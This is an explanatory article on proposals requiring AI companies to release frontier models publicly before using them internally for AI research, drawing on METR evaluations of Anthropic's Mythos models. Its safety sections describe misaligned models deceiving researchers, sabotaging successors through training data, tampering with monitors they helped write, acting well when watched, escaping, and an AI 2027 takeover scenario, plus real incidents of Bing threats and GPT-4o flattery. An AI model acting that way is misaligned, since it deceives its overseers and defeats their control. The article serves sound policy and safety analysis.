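# Requiring AI companies to release models externally before using them internally

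## How AI companies use models before releasing them

A release-first rule would forbid an AI company from using a new model internally until it had released that model to the public. The strict form of the rule covers every internal use, while the narrow form, which most proponents defend, covers only the use of a model to develop more capable models. The rule remains a proposal. The idea was mentioned in mid-2026 in a footnote to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, and it became a concrete proposal in November and December in Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (2026) and Dwarkesh Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026).

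The rule targets frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI make heavy use of the frontier models they build, and their staff can have a new one weeks or months before any customer does. Much of the dispute is about how long that head start is and what the staff do with it. The best public evidence concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent part of 2026 studying the company from the inside.

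### From the end of training to public release

A company first trains a model on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training, and then trains it further to follow instructions, write code and refuse certain requests. It saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, along the way. Staff may already be working with an early checkpoint while the company is still improving the version it plans to sell, so the point at which training ends can be unclear.

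Companies then test the model, and outsiders do some of the testing. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research capabilities. It also had API access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. METR's earlier check of Mythos 5 was less thorough. METR (2026) ran that model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR had to rely on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to conclude that the model's abilities were roughly what one would expect.

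Outside testers also often see an unfinished model. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, and the summary came out on 9 November. METR (2026) examined a snapshot that it lists elsewhere as "Model 3 Early".

METR calls all of these evaluations "predeployment", meaning before public deployment. Internal deployment, which makes a model available only within the company that developed it, can begin before outside tests finish. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic first deployed a version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. METR's summary for Mythos 5 appeared fifteen weeks later, on 9 June. The two versions were not identical, though they seem to have come from the same pre-training run. This order of events was not new. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had already objected that the big developers' safety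 policies centred on tests before public release.

Between internal use and public release, companies sometimes do a limited release, giving the model only to selected outside partners. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave partners access to Mythos, is the standard example. *Beware delaying public deployment* does not count a limited release as public deployment, and guesses that it misses most of the benefits of public deployment.

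Releasing a model publicly then takes a good deal of work that has little to do with how capable it is. Patel's examples include building classifiers that catch dangerous requests, designing the product's interface, arranging secure deployment with outside cloud companies, and dealing with lawyers and the press. Companies also train the model further on tasks that customers want but their own researchers mostly don't, such as making slide decks and animated videos. This work accounts for part of any delay, so staff would have access before the public even if nobody had safety worries about the model.

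The version of a model that staff use can also differ from the one customers get. Companies need not apply the same refusals and monitoring to employees as to the public. For example, *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic has begun trying to stop users from applying its models to frontier AI development, and a company that imposed the same block on its own researchers would lose much of what it wants the model for.

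Internal copies also work more closely with the company's own systems than customers' copies do. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, so the model is constantly changing software the company runs on. This closeness can matter even during testing. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points to an OpenAI report on a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, during evaluations. OpenAI listed it among its misalignment reports, which describe models pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

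Companies also devote far more computing power to running their own models than ordinary users have. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), put the difference at something like 10,000 times. That figure is loose and probably not meant as a measurement, but it illustrates that companies would still use a model more than ordinary users even if both had equal access to it.

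### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Most of the argument in 2026 refers to one family of models, Anthropic's Mythos, which the company's staff had from 24 February. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company first had "Mythos-class" models in February, gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence in the following months, and made the models generally available in June, once stronger safeguards were ready.

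That seems to conflict with *Beware delaying public deployment*, which described Mythos, four months after its first internal use, as "yet to be publicly released". The difference is probably due to the names. The model released to the public in June was Claude Fable 5, which Patel treats as the public counterpart of Mythos. The wait ended in June if Fable counts as a release of Mythos-class capability, but continued if only the model called Mythos counts. Any release-first rule therefore has to specify how similar the public model must be to the one the staff are using.

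Anthropic withdrew Fable soon after releasing it. *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Olang', 2026) dates the withdrawal to Friday 12 June, when a US government directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. General availability began in June, so the public release must have come in the first twelve days of that month, a little over three months after staff first had access to Mythos. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on the sudden shutdown by 16 June. At the end of July, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned American developers that the government could suspend a flagship product with little notice. Fable later returned, and by early December a successor, Fable 5.2, was the best publicly available model.

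The directive suspended access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Read literally, that covers Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers, which may be why *Beware delaying public deployment* says the directive could have delayed internal use too. It also says the directive did not delay development.

Unreleased models existed before 2026. One of the internal models in METR's November report is labeled "Unreleased 2022", after the year Anthropic finished training it. But a long and visible interval before the release of a leading product seems new. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of employees' code output that marks earlier models, from Claude 1 to Claude Opus 4.5, with one date each. The chart marks Mythos Preview, the early version that went to partners, with two dates, one for internal access and one for release.

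### Using a model to build the next one

AI R&D is the research and engineering that makes AI models more capable. It includes designing experiments, writing and debugging the code that runs them, preparing training data and interpreting results. A model can help with any of these. For example, in one of its recurring internal tests, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains an AI model and asks for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 got the code to roughly three times its original speed in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Mythos Preview got it to about 52 times in April 2026.

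Faster training code contributes fairly directly to the successor model. The same chips finish a run sooner, researchers can try more ideas each week, and whatever works goes into the next model. Gains of 52-fold are unlikely on Anthropic's largest training runs, because engineers have presumably already tuned that code hard and writing code is only one part of the job. The public could not use Mythos Preview in April, so this is the kind of work that the narrow rule would postpone.

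Anthropic's typical engineer now merges about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable ones, which then do the same. In a December thread under *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), on the web forum LessWrong, one reader insisted that by definition no human oversees the process. Another answered that the term has no agreed definition, and that under some definitions it has already started. It is more useful to treat recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end, an engineer asks a model to speed up a piece of code and checks the result, and at the other, models choose the research questions, run the experiments and train their successors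 without people.

Anthropic had clearly moved between those ends by 2026, but how far is uncertain. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, it still thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that partial automation was already speeding up Anthropic's AI R&D. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to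 AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

### How large the gap is

The internal-public gap is the difference, in capability or in time, between the best model used inside a company and the best one the public can use. Measuring the capability gap requires a common scale. METR's report uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created. Such an index uses the scores of many models on many benchmarks to jointly estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Each model gets one number, which can be compared even between models that did not all take the same tests. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, compares this number to the total score on a university entrance exam.

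METR plotted Anthropic's models on this scale by date, placing each public model at its release date and each internal snapshot at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Brinton used that chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from the arrival of the first Mythos snapshot in late February to the arrival of an unreleased model, "Model 4", in late September. On average, the best internal model scored about 5 points higher.

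The average gap is about 5 if Fable counts as public from its release onward, including the days when it was withdrawn. It rises only slightly, to 5.4, if those days count as days without Fable, because the best public model was then an older and weaker one. The second method better describes what the public could use. The first is arguably fairer to Anthropic, since the government, not the company, took the model away.

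Index points are easier to interpret when converted into time. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart in several ways, uses a trend of 29 points a year, at which 5 points take about nine weeks. The table applies the same conversion to Brinton's averages and to two later comparisons, one based on scores that 新智元 took from METR's report and the other on figures that Anthropic published in early December and Lifland passed on.

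| Period | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap in points | Gap at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February to late September 2026, average (Brinton) | varies | varies | about 5 | about 9 weeks |
| Same period, with Fable's withdrawal counted (Brinton) | varies | varies | 5.4 | about 10 weeks |
| October 2026 (新智元) | Model 4, 178.6 | Opus 5.5, 174.5 | 4.1 | about 7 weeks |
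| Early December 2026 (Lifland) | unnamed, 186.3 | Fable 5.2, 179.4 | 6.9 | about 12 weeks |

The gap may be growing, but the last row does not prove it, because a figure for one day is not comparable with a seven-month average. The gap jumps whenever staff get a new model and shrinks whenever the company releases one, so a one-day figure depends heavily on the day chosen. Brinton's period begins when Mythos opened the gap, which tends to make his average higher than if he had included the quieter months before. Lifland says 6.9 points is about the jump from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

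Some of the measured gap is also between versions of the same model. dprkay noticed that two of the internal snapshots share dates with public models, and inferred that they are different checkpoints from the same pre-training run. These snapshots differ from the public models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress, which looks like the ordinary finishing of a product. That explanation does not fit the months when staff had Mythos and the public had no model of its class.

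*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the leap that Mythos Preview made, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would make its models score higher on the company's index than on Epoch AI's independent one. Inflating every Claude model's score by the same amount would not change the gap between models, but inflating the newest models' scores most would make the gap look too big. METR, by contrast, considered the possibility that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

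The dates probably understate how long models are used internally before release. METR's chart dates an internal model from when most employees could use it, but a company may give a model to a small research group well before that. The chart also covers only one company, so it gives no figure for OpenAI or Google.

A delay in public release matters more when AI progress is faster. Patel makes this point about the future, and METR's estimates can be used to quantify it. METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the recent pace is 29 points a year, the earlier pace was about 15. A two-month wait for the public version would have left outsiders about two and a half points behind at the earlier pace, and leaves them nearly five behind now.

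## What the rule would require, and the versions proposed

The first proposals for dealing with internal models called only for more outside scrutiny and left companies free to use them. In January 2025, METR compared testing before public release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the customer. A frontier model can do harm before it has any customers. A company could address METR's concern by testing a model earlier, without releasing it.

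### From outside access to release first

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, also from 2025, asked companies to do more than test models earlier. The group, a forecasting organisation best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wanted companies to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model still in internal use. The researchers would probe the models for dangerous behaviour and work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intended. The company would monitor the researchers heavily.

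The proposal included other requirements besides access. Once its models reached an agreed benchmark score, a company would publish its internal models' best results. It would also maintain a "safety case", a public document explaining why the company believes it is not endangering people, and let its employees criticise that document publicly without asking permission.

The essay's author had earlier opposed openness because he expected it to cause a race that somebody careless would win. By 2025 he thought rivals would race about as hard whatever the leading company disclosed. He was more worried that a few dozen people inside one company would have to judge whether to trust an AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He proposed a compromise between secrecy and publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), in which outside researchers could study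 the model but terrorists could not download it. A company that gave researchers this access could still use the model for AI R&D from the first day.

By mid-2026 the same group doubted that selected outsiders were enough. *Beware delaying public deployment* mainly recommended that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment. One of its footnotes contains the first clear statement of a release-first rule. The best policy, according to the footnote, would be for companies to release a model publicly before using it for internal AI R&D, "at least for models nearly or fully capable of automating AI R&D".

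Whether that condition would have covered any model of 2026 depends on what "nearly" means, since METR doubted that even Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D. Somebody would have to judge whether each new model met the condition, and would probably need to test it inside the company first. The group also concedes in the footnote that internal use may help a company find out whether its model is aligned, but would still prefer companies to try a model in lower-stakes settings before letting it work on AI R&D.

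Another 2026 proposal, published on LessWrong as "internal model transparency", would require a company that deploys a model internally to serve the same model to researchers at rival companies. The aim is to make automated AI research less attractive as a way to beat competitors. If Anthropic builds an excellent coding model and Google DeepMind's researchers can use it too, Anthropic gets less of an advantage from it.

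Companies currently restrict their rivals' access to their models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. A law could start with American companies and extend to Chinese ones through an agreement between the two governments. It could also give independent evaluators access. But the proposal leaves important terms open, including which companies would count as rivals and how to stop a company from charging them absurd prices or serving them a weakened version.

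Rival access would require a company to share a model with its rivals as soon as it starts using the model internally. The company never has to delay its own use, and the public might never see the model, so this isn't really a release-first rule. Like the later proposals, though, it reflects the idea that a company shouldn't have its best research tool to itself.

On 24 November, Brinton proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal R&D. The rule would apply to every model, however capable. He did not expect it to slow AI development enough by itself, but he liked it because it was clear, would not badly damage the companies' revenue, and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

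Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive endorsed a different restriction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) included speed limits on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. The limit he had in mind was a fixed waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI R&D. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as suggesting 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had already written about this idea under the name "deployment lags".

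In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on 2 December, Patel (2026) supported Amodei's waiting period but proposed amending it so that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. He wanted the rule to apply to the whole AI industry.

The table sets the five proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who must get access | When use for AI R&D may begin |
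|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | All models in internal use | At least 10,000 outside researchers | At once |
| *Beware delaying public deployment* | At least those nearly or fully able to automate AI R&D | The public | After release |
| Rival access | Models deployed inside a company | Researchers at rival companies | At once |
| Brinton | All models | The public | On release |
| Patel | All models | The public | After 90 days of public use |

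Patel worded his amendment in two ways that don't quite match. He first wrote that the company must deploy the model publicly "during this waiting period", which would allow the period to start when training ends and the release to come partway through. His next sentence requires at least 90 days of public deployment, so the 90 days can't start before release. Others have adopted the second wording, which is more exact. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes a waiting period that starts only when the public gets the model, though it gives the length as 60 days.

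### The strict form and the narrow form

None of these writers defends the strict form of the rule. Patel's rule is about building a successor. In his example, Anthropic couldn't use Mythos "for internal AI R&D" unless Fable was also out. He comes closest to the strict form when he refers in passing to the 90 days as an "external-use-only waiting period", which taken literally would also keep a company's accountants and lawyers from using the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, also reads the proposal as a limit on AI R&D, and he fears that it would create perverse incentives.

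Without exceptions, the strict form of the rule would require companies to release models before anyone had tested them. A company has to use a model internally to find out what it can do, train it to refuse dangerous requests and check that its classifiers work. Any workable strict rule would therefore need an exception for testing and safety work, and probably another for giving outside evaluators access.

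Even with those exceptions, the strict form would prevent many uses that have little to do with the proponents' worry. Staff couldn't use an unreleased model to answer customers' emails, review contracts or look for security holes in the company's own network. But the strict form is simpler to apply, because an inspector could establish a violation just by finding an unreleased model doing ordinary work. Under the narrow form, the inspector would also have to establish what the work was for.

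The narrow form has to specify what counts as AI R&D, and the proposals do this differently. Brinton writes of "internal R&D", which could include a company's research on new medicines, but his title and his concern with an intelligence explosion suggest that he means AI R&D. Patel writes of developing a successor. Amodei's suggested law would stop companies from using a model to "enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models. Anthropic's voluntary commitment applies to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes that commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* in order to attack it as far too weak.

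The difference between a project's aim and its effect could matter a lot. Suppose a researcher asks an unreleased model to write a tool that monitors training runs for signs of misalignment, and the tool also catches ordinary bugs that would have ruined some runs. The researcher's aim was safety, so Anthropic's commitment would seem to allow the work. A law based on effects might forbid it, because catching those bugs would make the next model better or let it arrive sooner. Safety researchers would presumably prefer a rule based on aims, since they would otherwise have to study new models with older tools.

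Ordinary programming raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a company's products and training runs can share code. An engineer who uses a new model to repair a storage system may be helping customers while also speeding up development of the next model. A narrow rule could cover only direct work on models, such as running experiments and writing training code. If the rule instead covered anything that contributes to models, it would be close to the strict form for a company where most technical work does so in some way.

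### What the public must get

A company meets Patel's condition of public release by deploying the model to users, as it does with its existing products, and it doesn't have to publish the weights. Time in a limited release like Project Glasswing would not count, because he measures time in public use.

Patel thinks that before releasing a model, companies should make it honest and helpful, and build the classifiers and monitors that keep users from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. He sets no limit on how long this may take, and none is needed to stop a company from using the model for AI R&D in the meantime, because that use must also wait until the release. A company could also abandon a model instead of releasing it.

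Brinton's condition is also compatible with safeguards, because companies' ordinary public releases already include them. Unlike Patel's, it would let a company start using a model for AI R&D within hours of releasing it, before users had found out much about the model.

The most consequential safeguard is a refusal to help with AI research. Patel thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse frontier machine-learning research. Otherwise, a foreign competitor could use a new American model to build a successor to it while the American company was still waiting out its 90 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* also allows such a block, on the grounds that helping other developers' AI R&D is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models publicly.

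With that block in place, however, the public would spend 90 days using a model that had been prevented from doing the work the company wants it for. Users could still discover that it deceives people or ignores instructions when writing other software. They would learn less about how it behaves as an AI researcher, for example when someone asks it to design an experiment on a new model.

The rival-access proposal can't allow this block, because it is meant to give competitors the same research tool that the company's own staff have, and a model that refused to do AI research would be a weakened version. Both proposals would open up internal models, but a company could comply with Patel's while giving its rivals no help with AI R&D.

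### A worked timeline

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0, works on safeguards and the product, and releases the model to the public on day 45. Assume that the company has not used earlier checkpoints for AI R&D, that the public version is close enough to the internal one to count, and that every rule covers this model. The table shows when the company's researchers could start using the model for AI R&D under each rule.

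| Rule | Released on day 45 | Never released |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Brinton's rule | Day 45 | Not allowed |
| 90-day waiting period from the end of training | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Patel's rule | Day 135 | Not allowed |

On day 60, researchers under Anthropic's voluntary wait would have been using the model for more than six weeks, and researchers under Brinton's rule for about two weeks. Under the other two restrictions, researchers would still be working with an older model. AI R&D would continue, because the company could use any earlier model that had already met the conditions.

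The order of the rows depends on the release date. If the company releases the model on day *R*, AI R&D use can begin on day *R* under Brinton's rule and on day *R* + 90 under Patel's. Brinton's rule is stricter than a 90-day waiting period only if the company takes more than 90 days to release the model. Patel's is stricter than that waiting period unless the company releases the model on the day training ends, in which case the two are equal. With the 60 days that AdamYedidia gives, AI R&D use in the example could begin on day 105. Under Patel's looser first wording, which starts the clock at the end of training, it could begin on day 90.

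At the rate dprkay used for Anthropic's models, 29 index points a year, the frontier would advance by about 1 point during a 14-day delay, 3.6 points in 45 days, 7 points in 90 and almost 11 points in 135. These figures roughly measure how outdated a model would be when its developers could first use it for AI R&D. They are probably too high for the longer delays, since progress would presumably slow if researchers had to work with older models.

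Mythos is a real but imperfect example, because the known date is when Anthropic's staff first had it, 24 February 2026, and not when training ended. Counting from that date, a 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March and a 90-day wait on 25 May. Brinton's rule would have allowed Mythos to be used for AI R&D from early June, when Fable was released. In April, when Anthropic tested how much Mythos Preview could speed up training code, only the 14-day wait would have been over.

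Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could have started using Mythos for AI R&D on 30 August at the earliest, and only if the waiting period kept running after it withdrew Fable on 12 June. Stopping the waiting period at that point seems more natural, since the public can't find faults in a model nobody can use. Either way, Mythos would have become available for AI R&D at most about a month before late September, when most of Anthropic's staff actually got the much newer Model 4. But Anthropic might have released Fable sooner if its own research had depended on the release, and Model 4 might not have existed by September if Mythos had been off limits.

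The proposals differ most over a model that the company never releases. Under a fixed waiting period, the company can keep the model secret and still use it to build every later one after waiting 14 or 90 days. Brinton and Patel would keep that model out of AI R&D permanently. The narrow form of their rules would still let staff use it for other work, such as defending the company's network, while the strict form would allow little besides testing. Under the rival-access proposal, the company could use the model for AI R&D immediately, without releasing it publicly, as long as its competitors could use it too.

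A company might hold a model back because it would be unprofitable to sell or because the company considers it too dangerous. A release-first rule would bar internal use in both cases. Patel intends this result for the dangerous model, since he thinks a model unfit for the public is even less fit to build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds in its footnote that a model posing an unacceptable risk in either internal or public use might be too dangerous to train at all, because it could escape from the company or persuade people to deploy it. A release-first rule would not remove that risk, because it takes effect only after the company has trained the model.

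## The safety case for releasing a model first

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios had more than two dozen sources, and one question under debate was whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Patel replied eight days later that internal-only use would be more dangerous than public release. If a company doesn't trust a model enough to let the public use it, he argued, it should trust the model even less to build the next one.

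### The argument in premises

Patel's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model.
2. The problems a company must solve before releasing a model to the public are a subset of the problems it must solve before letting that model build its successor.
3. So a model that is too dangerous for the public is too dangerous for AI R&D.

The title of Brinton's post is this conclusion almost word for word, although the post opens with transparency and the race between companies.

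The conclusion follows from premise 2 alone. If every problem on the public list is also on the research list, a model that fails the public list also fails the research list, whichever use is more dangerous. Premise 1 supports AdamYedidia's looser argument that a company should take the lower-stakes risk with a model first, and shouldn't take the higher-stakes risk if it can't convince itself that the lower-stakes one is acceptable.

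This looser argument depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be, but it doesn't require the two lists to overlap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that strangers will use a model for a serious cyberattack, and a 0.1 percent chance that the model will sabotage its successor. Using the model for research is then ten times as risky as releasing it if the sabotage would be 1,000 times as bad as the attack, but only a tenth as risky if the sabotage would be 10 times as bad.

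Patel would rate a corrupted successor as a greater danger than a misused model. He calls recursive self-improvement "by far the most dangerous thing our species will ever do", and argues that the next model will be able to do everything people fear from the current one, plus things the current one can't. That is a good reason to think a corrupted successor would be worse, but it doesn't establish how much worse or how likely the corruption is.

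An argument from Patel's own side also complicates premise 1. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a model would need more capability to take over the world directly from inside a company than from public deployment, where it has more people and systems to work with. That makes release the more dangerous step for a direct takeover. The post still recommends intervening before internal use because of what a model might do to its successors.

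### Do the two lists overlap?

METR's 2025 essay on internal use gives reasons to doubt premise 2. It argues that testing before release helps against malicious users but does little about employees who misuse a model, or about a model inside the company that sabotages research or tries to copy itself to outside computers. The main safety concern shifts from hostile users in public use to the model's own aims and its access to company systems in AI R&D.

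| Problem | Before public release | Before use for AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers trick the model into helping with a weapon | Essential | Minor, if the company controls who uses the model |
| The model deceives the person it works for | Important | Essential |
| The model tampers with training data or monitoring | Rarely arises, because customers can't give it access | Essential |
| Thieves steal the model's weights | Essential | Essential |

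Premise 2 requires that anything essential for release also be essential for research. Three of the rows fit, but the first doesn't.

A determined stranger might be able to trick a model into explaining how to make a biological weapon, even if the model has exactly the aims its developers intended. Releasing that model would be reckless, but using it inside the company might be fairly safe, because the company knows who its employees are, can record all their requests, and can limit access to those with a reason to use it. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related case, the "bad principal problem", in which making a model more faithful to its user does harm because the user has bad ends.

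Patel compares a company that keeps an unsafe model for its own research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and so leaves it at home with the baby. The comparison works if the model might cause harm without being prompted to. It works less well if the danger is that strangers could trick the model into causing harm, because fewer people inside the company would try to do that.

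He replies that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping somebody make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch a group of rogue agents inside the data centre. Agents are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, and rogue ones might poison the training data of future models or leave weaknesses in the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) meant to contain those models.

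Monitoring employees is easier than monitoring the public in one respect, because employees use the model far less. A monitor that raises too many false alarms for public use could therefore still be good enough internally. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one conversation or task in a thousand. Over a billion public conversations, it would raise a million false alarms, and the company would have to make it less sensitive or block many innocent customers. Over a million internal tasks, it would raise a thousand, which staff could review.

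Monitoring a model inside the company is harder in another respect. A customer who wants a weapon has to ask for it somewhere in the conversation and can't tamper with the monitor. A misaligned model that writes most of a company's code may have written part of the monitor and may have learned what it is designed to detect. The two problems differ enough that failing at one doesn't prove a company would fail at the other.

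Patel's reply works better as a presumption. A company that says its monitoring is inadequate for customers but adequate for AI R&D should have to explain why. For the model that strangers can trick, the company would have to know, and explain, that the model's own aims are sound. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Premise 2 is false as a claim about all models, but a company would have trouble showing that its own model is an exception.

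The opposite case is a misaligned model that behaves well in public. It honestly produces the code, contracts and travel plans that customers ask for. But when the company asks it to prepare training data for its successor, it slips in examples that would pass on its own aims. This model is consistent with premise 2, since a subset leaves room for problems that appear only on the longer list. But the model passes the public test, and Patel's conclusion is only about models that fail it.

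A release-first rule would therefore stop some dangerous models but let others through, and it might also make companies judge safety less strictly. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes a "dangerous valley", in which a model is safe enough that its developer has an incentive to deploy it, but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. Under a release-first rule, a company that released a borderline model could use it for research as well as earn revenue from it, so the company would have more reason to decide that the model was safe. Patel infers that a model unsafe for the public is also unsafe for research, but a company in a hurry could instead conclude that a model must be safe for the public because the company needs it for research. The developers' main objection to the rule is the harm that people could cause by misusing a model released this way.

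### How a model shapes its successors

The AI Futures Project's case for acting before internal use is about timing. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a loop in which a company uses a model internally to develop a more capable one, called AI++, and then releases AI++ to the public. If AI++ has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. If not, the company starts using AI++ for its own research, and the loop repeats.

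In this account the catastrophe happens after a public release. But according to the post, a safety check just before that release would probably come too late, because the goals of the AI that can take over depend on those of the AI that did the research. Once a misaligned model has full control of AI R&D, it can build a successor that shares its aims.

By then, stopping the successor's release would be very hard. The successor might be capable enough to appear safe, or to foresee its opponents' moves and beat them in the political struggle over whether to release it. Competition between companies or countries would push towards release, because the model would be extremely useful. Even if the company refused to release it, the model might escape or somebody might steal it.

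The group illustrates this with its scenario *AI 2027*. In late 2027, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI R&D and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, more than two years after the decision that mattered.

The scenario illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. Whether the research model's goals "determine" those of its successor depends on how much of the work people still do. If engineers choose the training data, set the tests and check the code, a misaligned model has few chances to pass on its goals. METR estimates that even Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't do all of the research alone, so the argument applies only partly to the models of 2026. The argument becomes stronger as people hand over more of the research to models.

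The same chain could also be beneficial, with each well-aligned model helping to align a slightly more capable one. But the post suggests that the goals of aligned AIs are probably less "sticky" over an intelligence explosion than those of misaligned ones. That seems plausible, because a misaligned model would have a motive to protect its goals from correction, while a well-aligned one would presumably let its developers change it. If so, a misaligned model early in the chain would do more lasting harm than a well-aligned one would do lasting good.

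All this is a strong argument for checking a model before it does AI R&D. But a private test or a fixed waiting period could come just as early, so the timing argument doesn't favour public release over either of them. Release has the further advantage of exposing faults in customers' work, where the stakes are lower. If a model lies to a customer about a spreadsheet, the harm is small and the company learns something about the model, but if it lies to a researcher about an experiment, the lie may affect how the company trains the next model. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how much a company would learn from public use.

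### What 90 quiet days would prove

Patel's essay largely persuaded AdamYedidia, who reads Patel as believing that a trouble-free period of public use would be strong evidence that a model is safe for recursive self-improvement. AdamYedidia is less convinced of this point.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a company thinks, before release, that there is a 20 percent chance its model is misaligned in a way that matters for AI R&D. Assume, generously, that a well-aligned model would never cause an alarm. The table shows the chance of misalignment that remains after 90 days without an alarm.

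| Share of misaligned models that public use would expose in 90 days | Chance that a quiet model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | About 2 percent |
| 50 percent | About 11 percent |
| 10 percent | About 18 percent |

A period of public use with no signs of misalignment is excellent evidence that a model is aligned if public use would expose nine in ten misaligned models. If it would expose only one in ten, the company has learned almost nothing and may feel much safer than it is. Nobody has measured this share for any frontier model.

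The most obvious reason the share could be low is that a model may behave well when it is watched. The usual worry is that it recognises a test and behaves well because of it. Public use has an advantage over a benchmark, since a company can't train a model in advance on everything that millions of strangers will ask. But a model could pass without recognising public use as a test. A customer's project doesn't contain the successor's training data, so a model trying to influence its successor would gain nothing by misbehaving there. If public models were blocked from doing AI research, a period without incidents would be even less informative.

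Somebody also has to notice the fault. Customers mostly see an agent's results, not the thousands of steps behind them, and many would assume a strange result was an ordinary mistake. A wrong answer in a chat is easy to spot, but a slight bias in a large dataset might go unnoticed for months.

### Faults that wide use has exposed

Still, the public has found faults that companies missed. In February 2023, early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that in long conversations it could threaten them or declare its love for them, and within two weeks Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after releasing it, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers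 had felt that the model was slightly off.

The GPT-4o case is especially good evidence for Patel's argument. The model flattered users excessively without hostile users tricking it into doing so. This fault matters for AI R&D, where a researcher needs to hear when an idea is bad. The company had run tests and received an early warning from people, but the problem became obvious only after a large-scale release.

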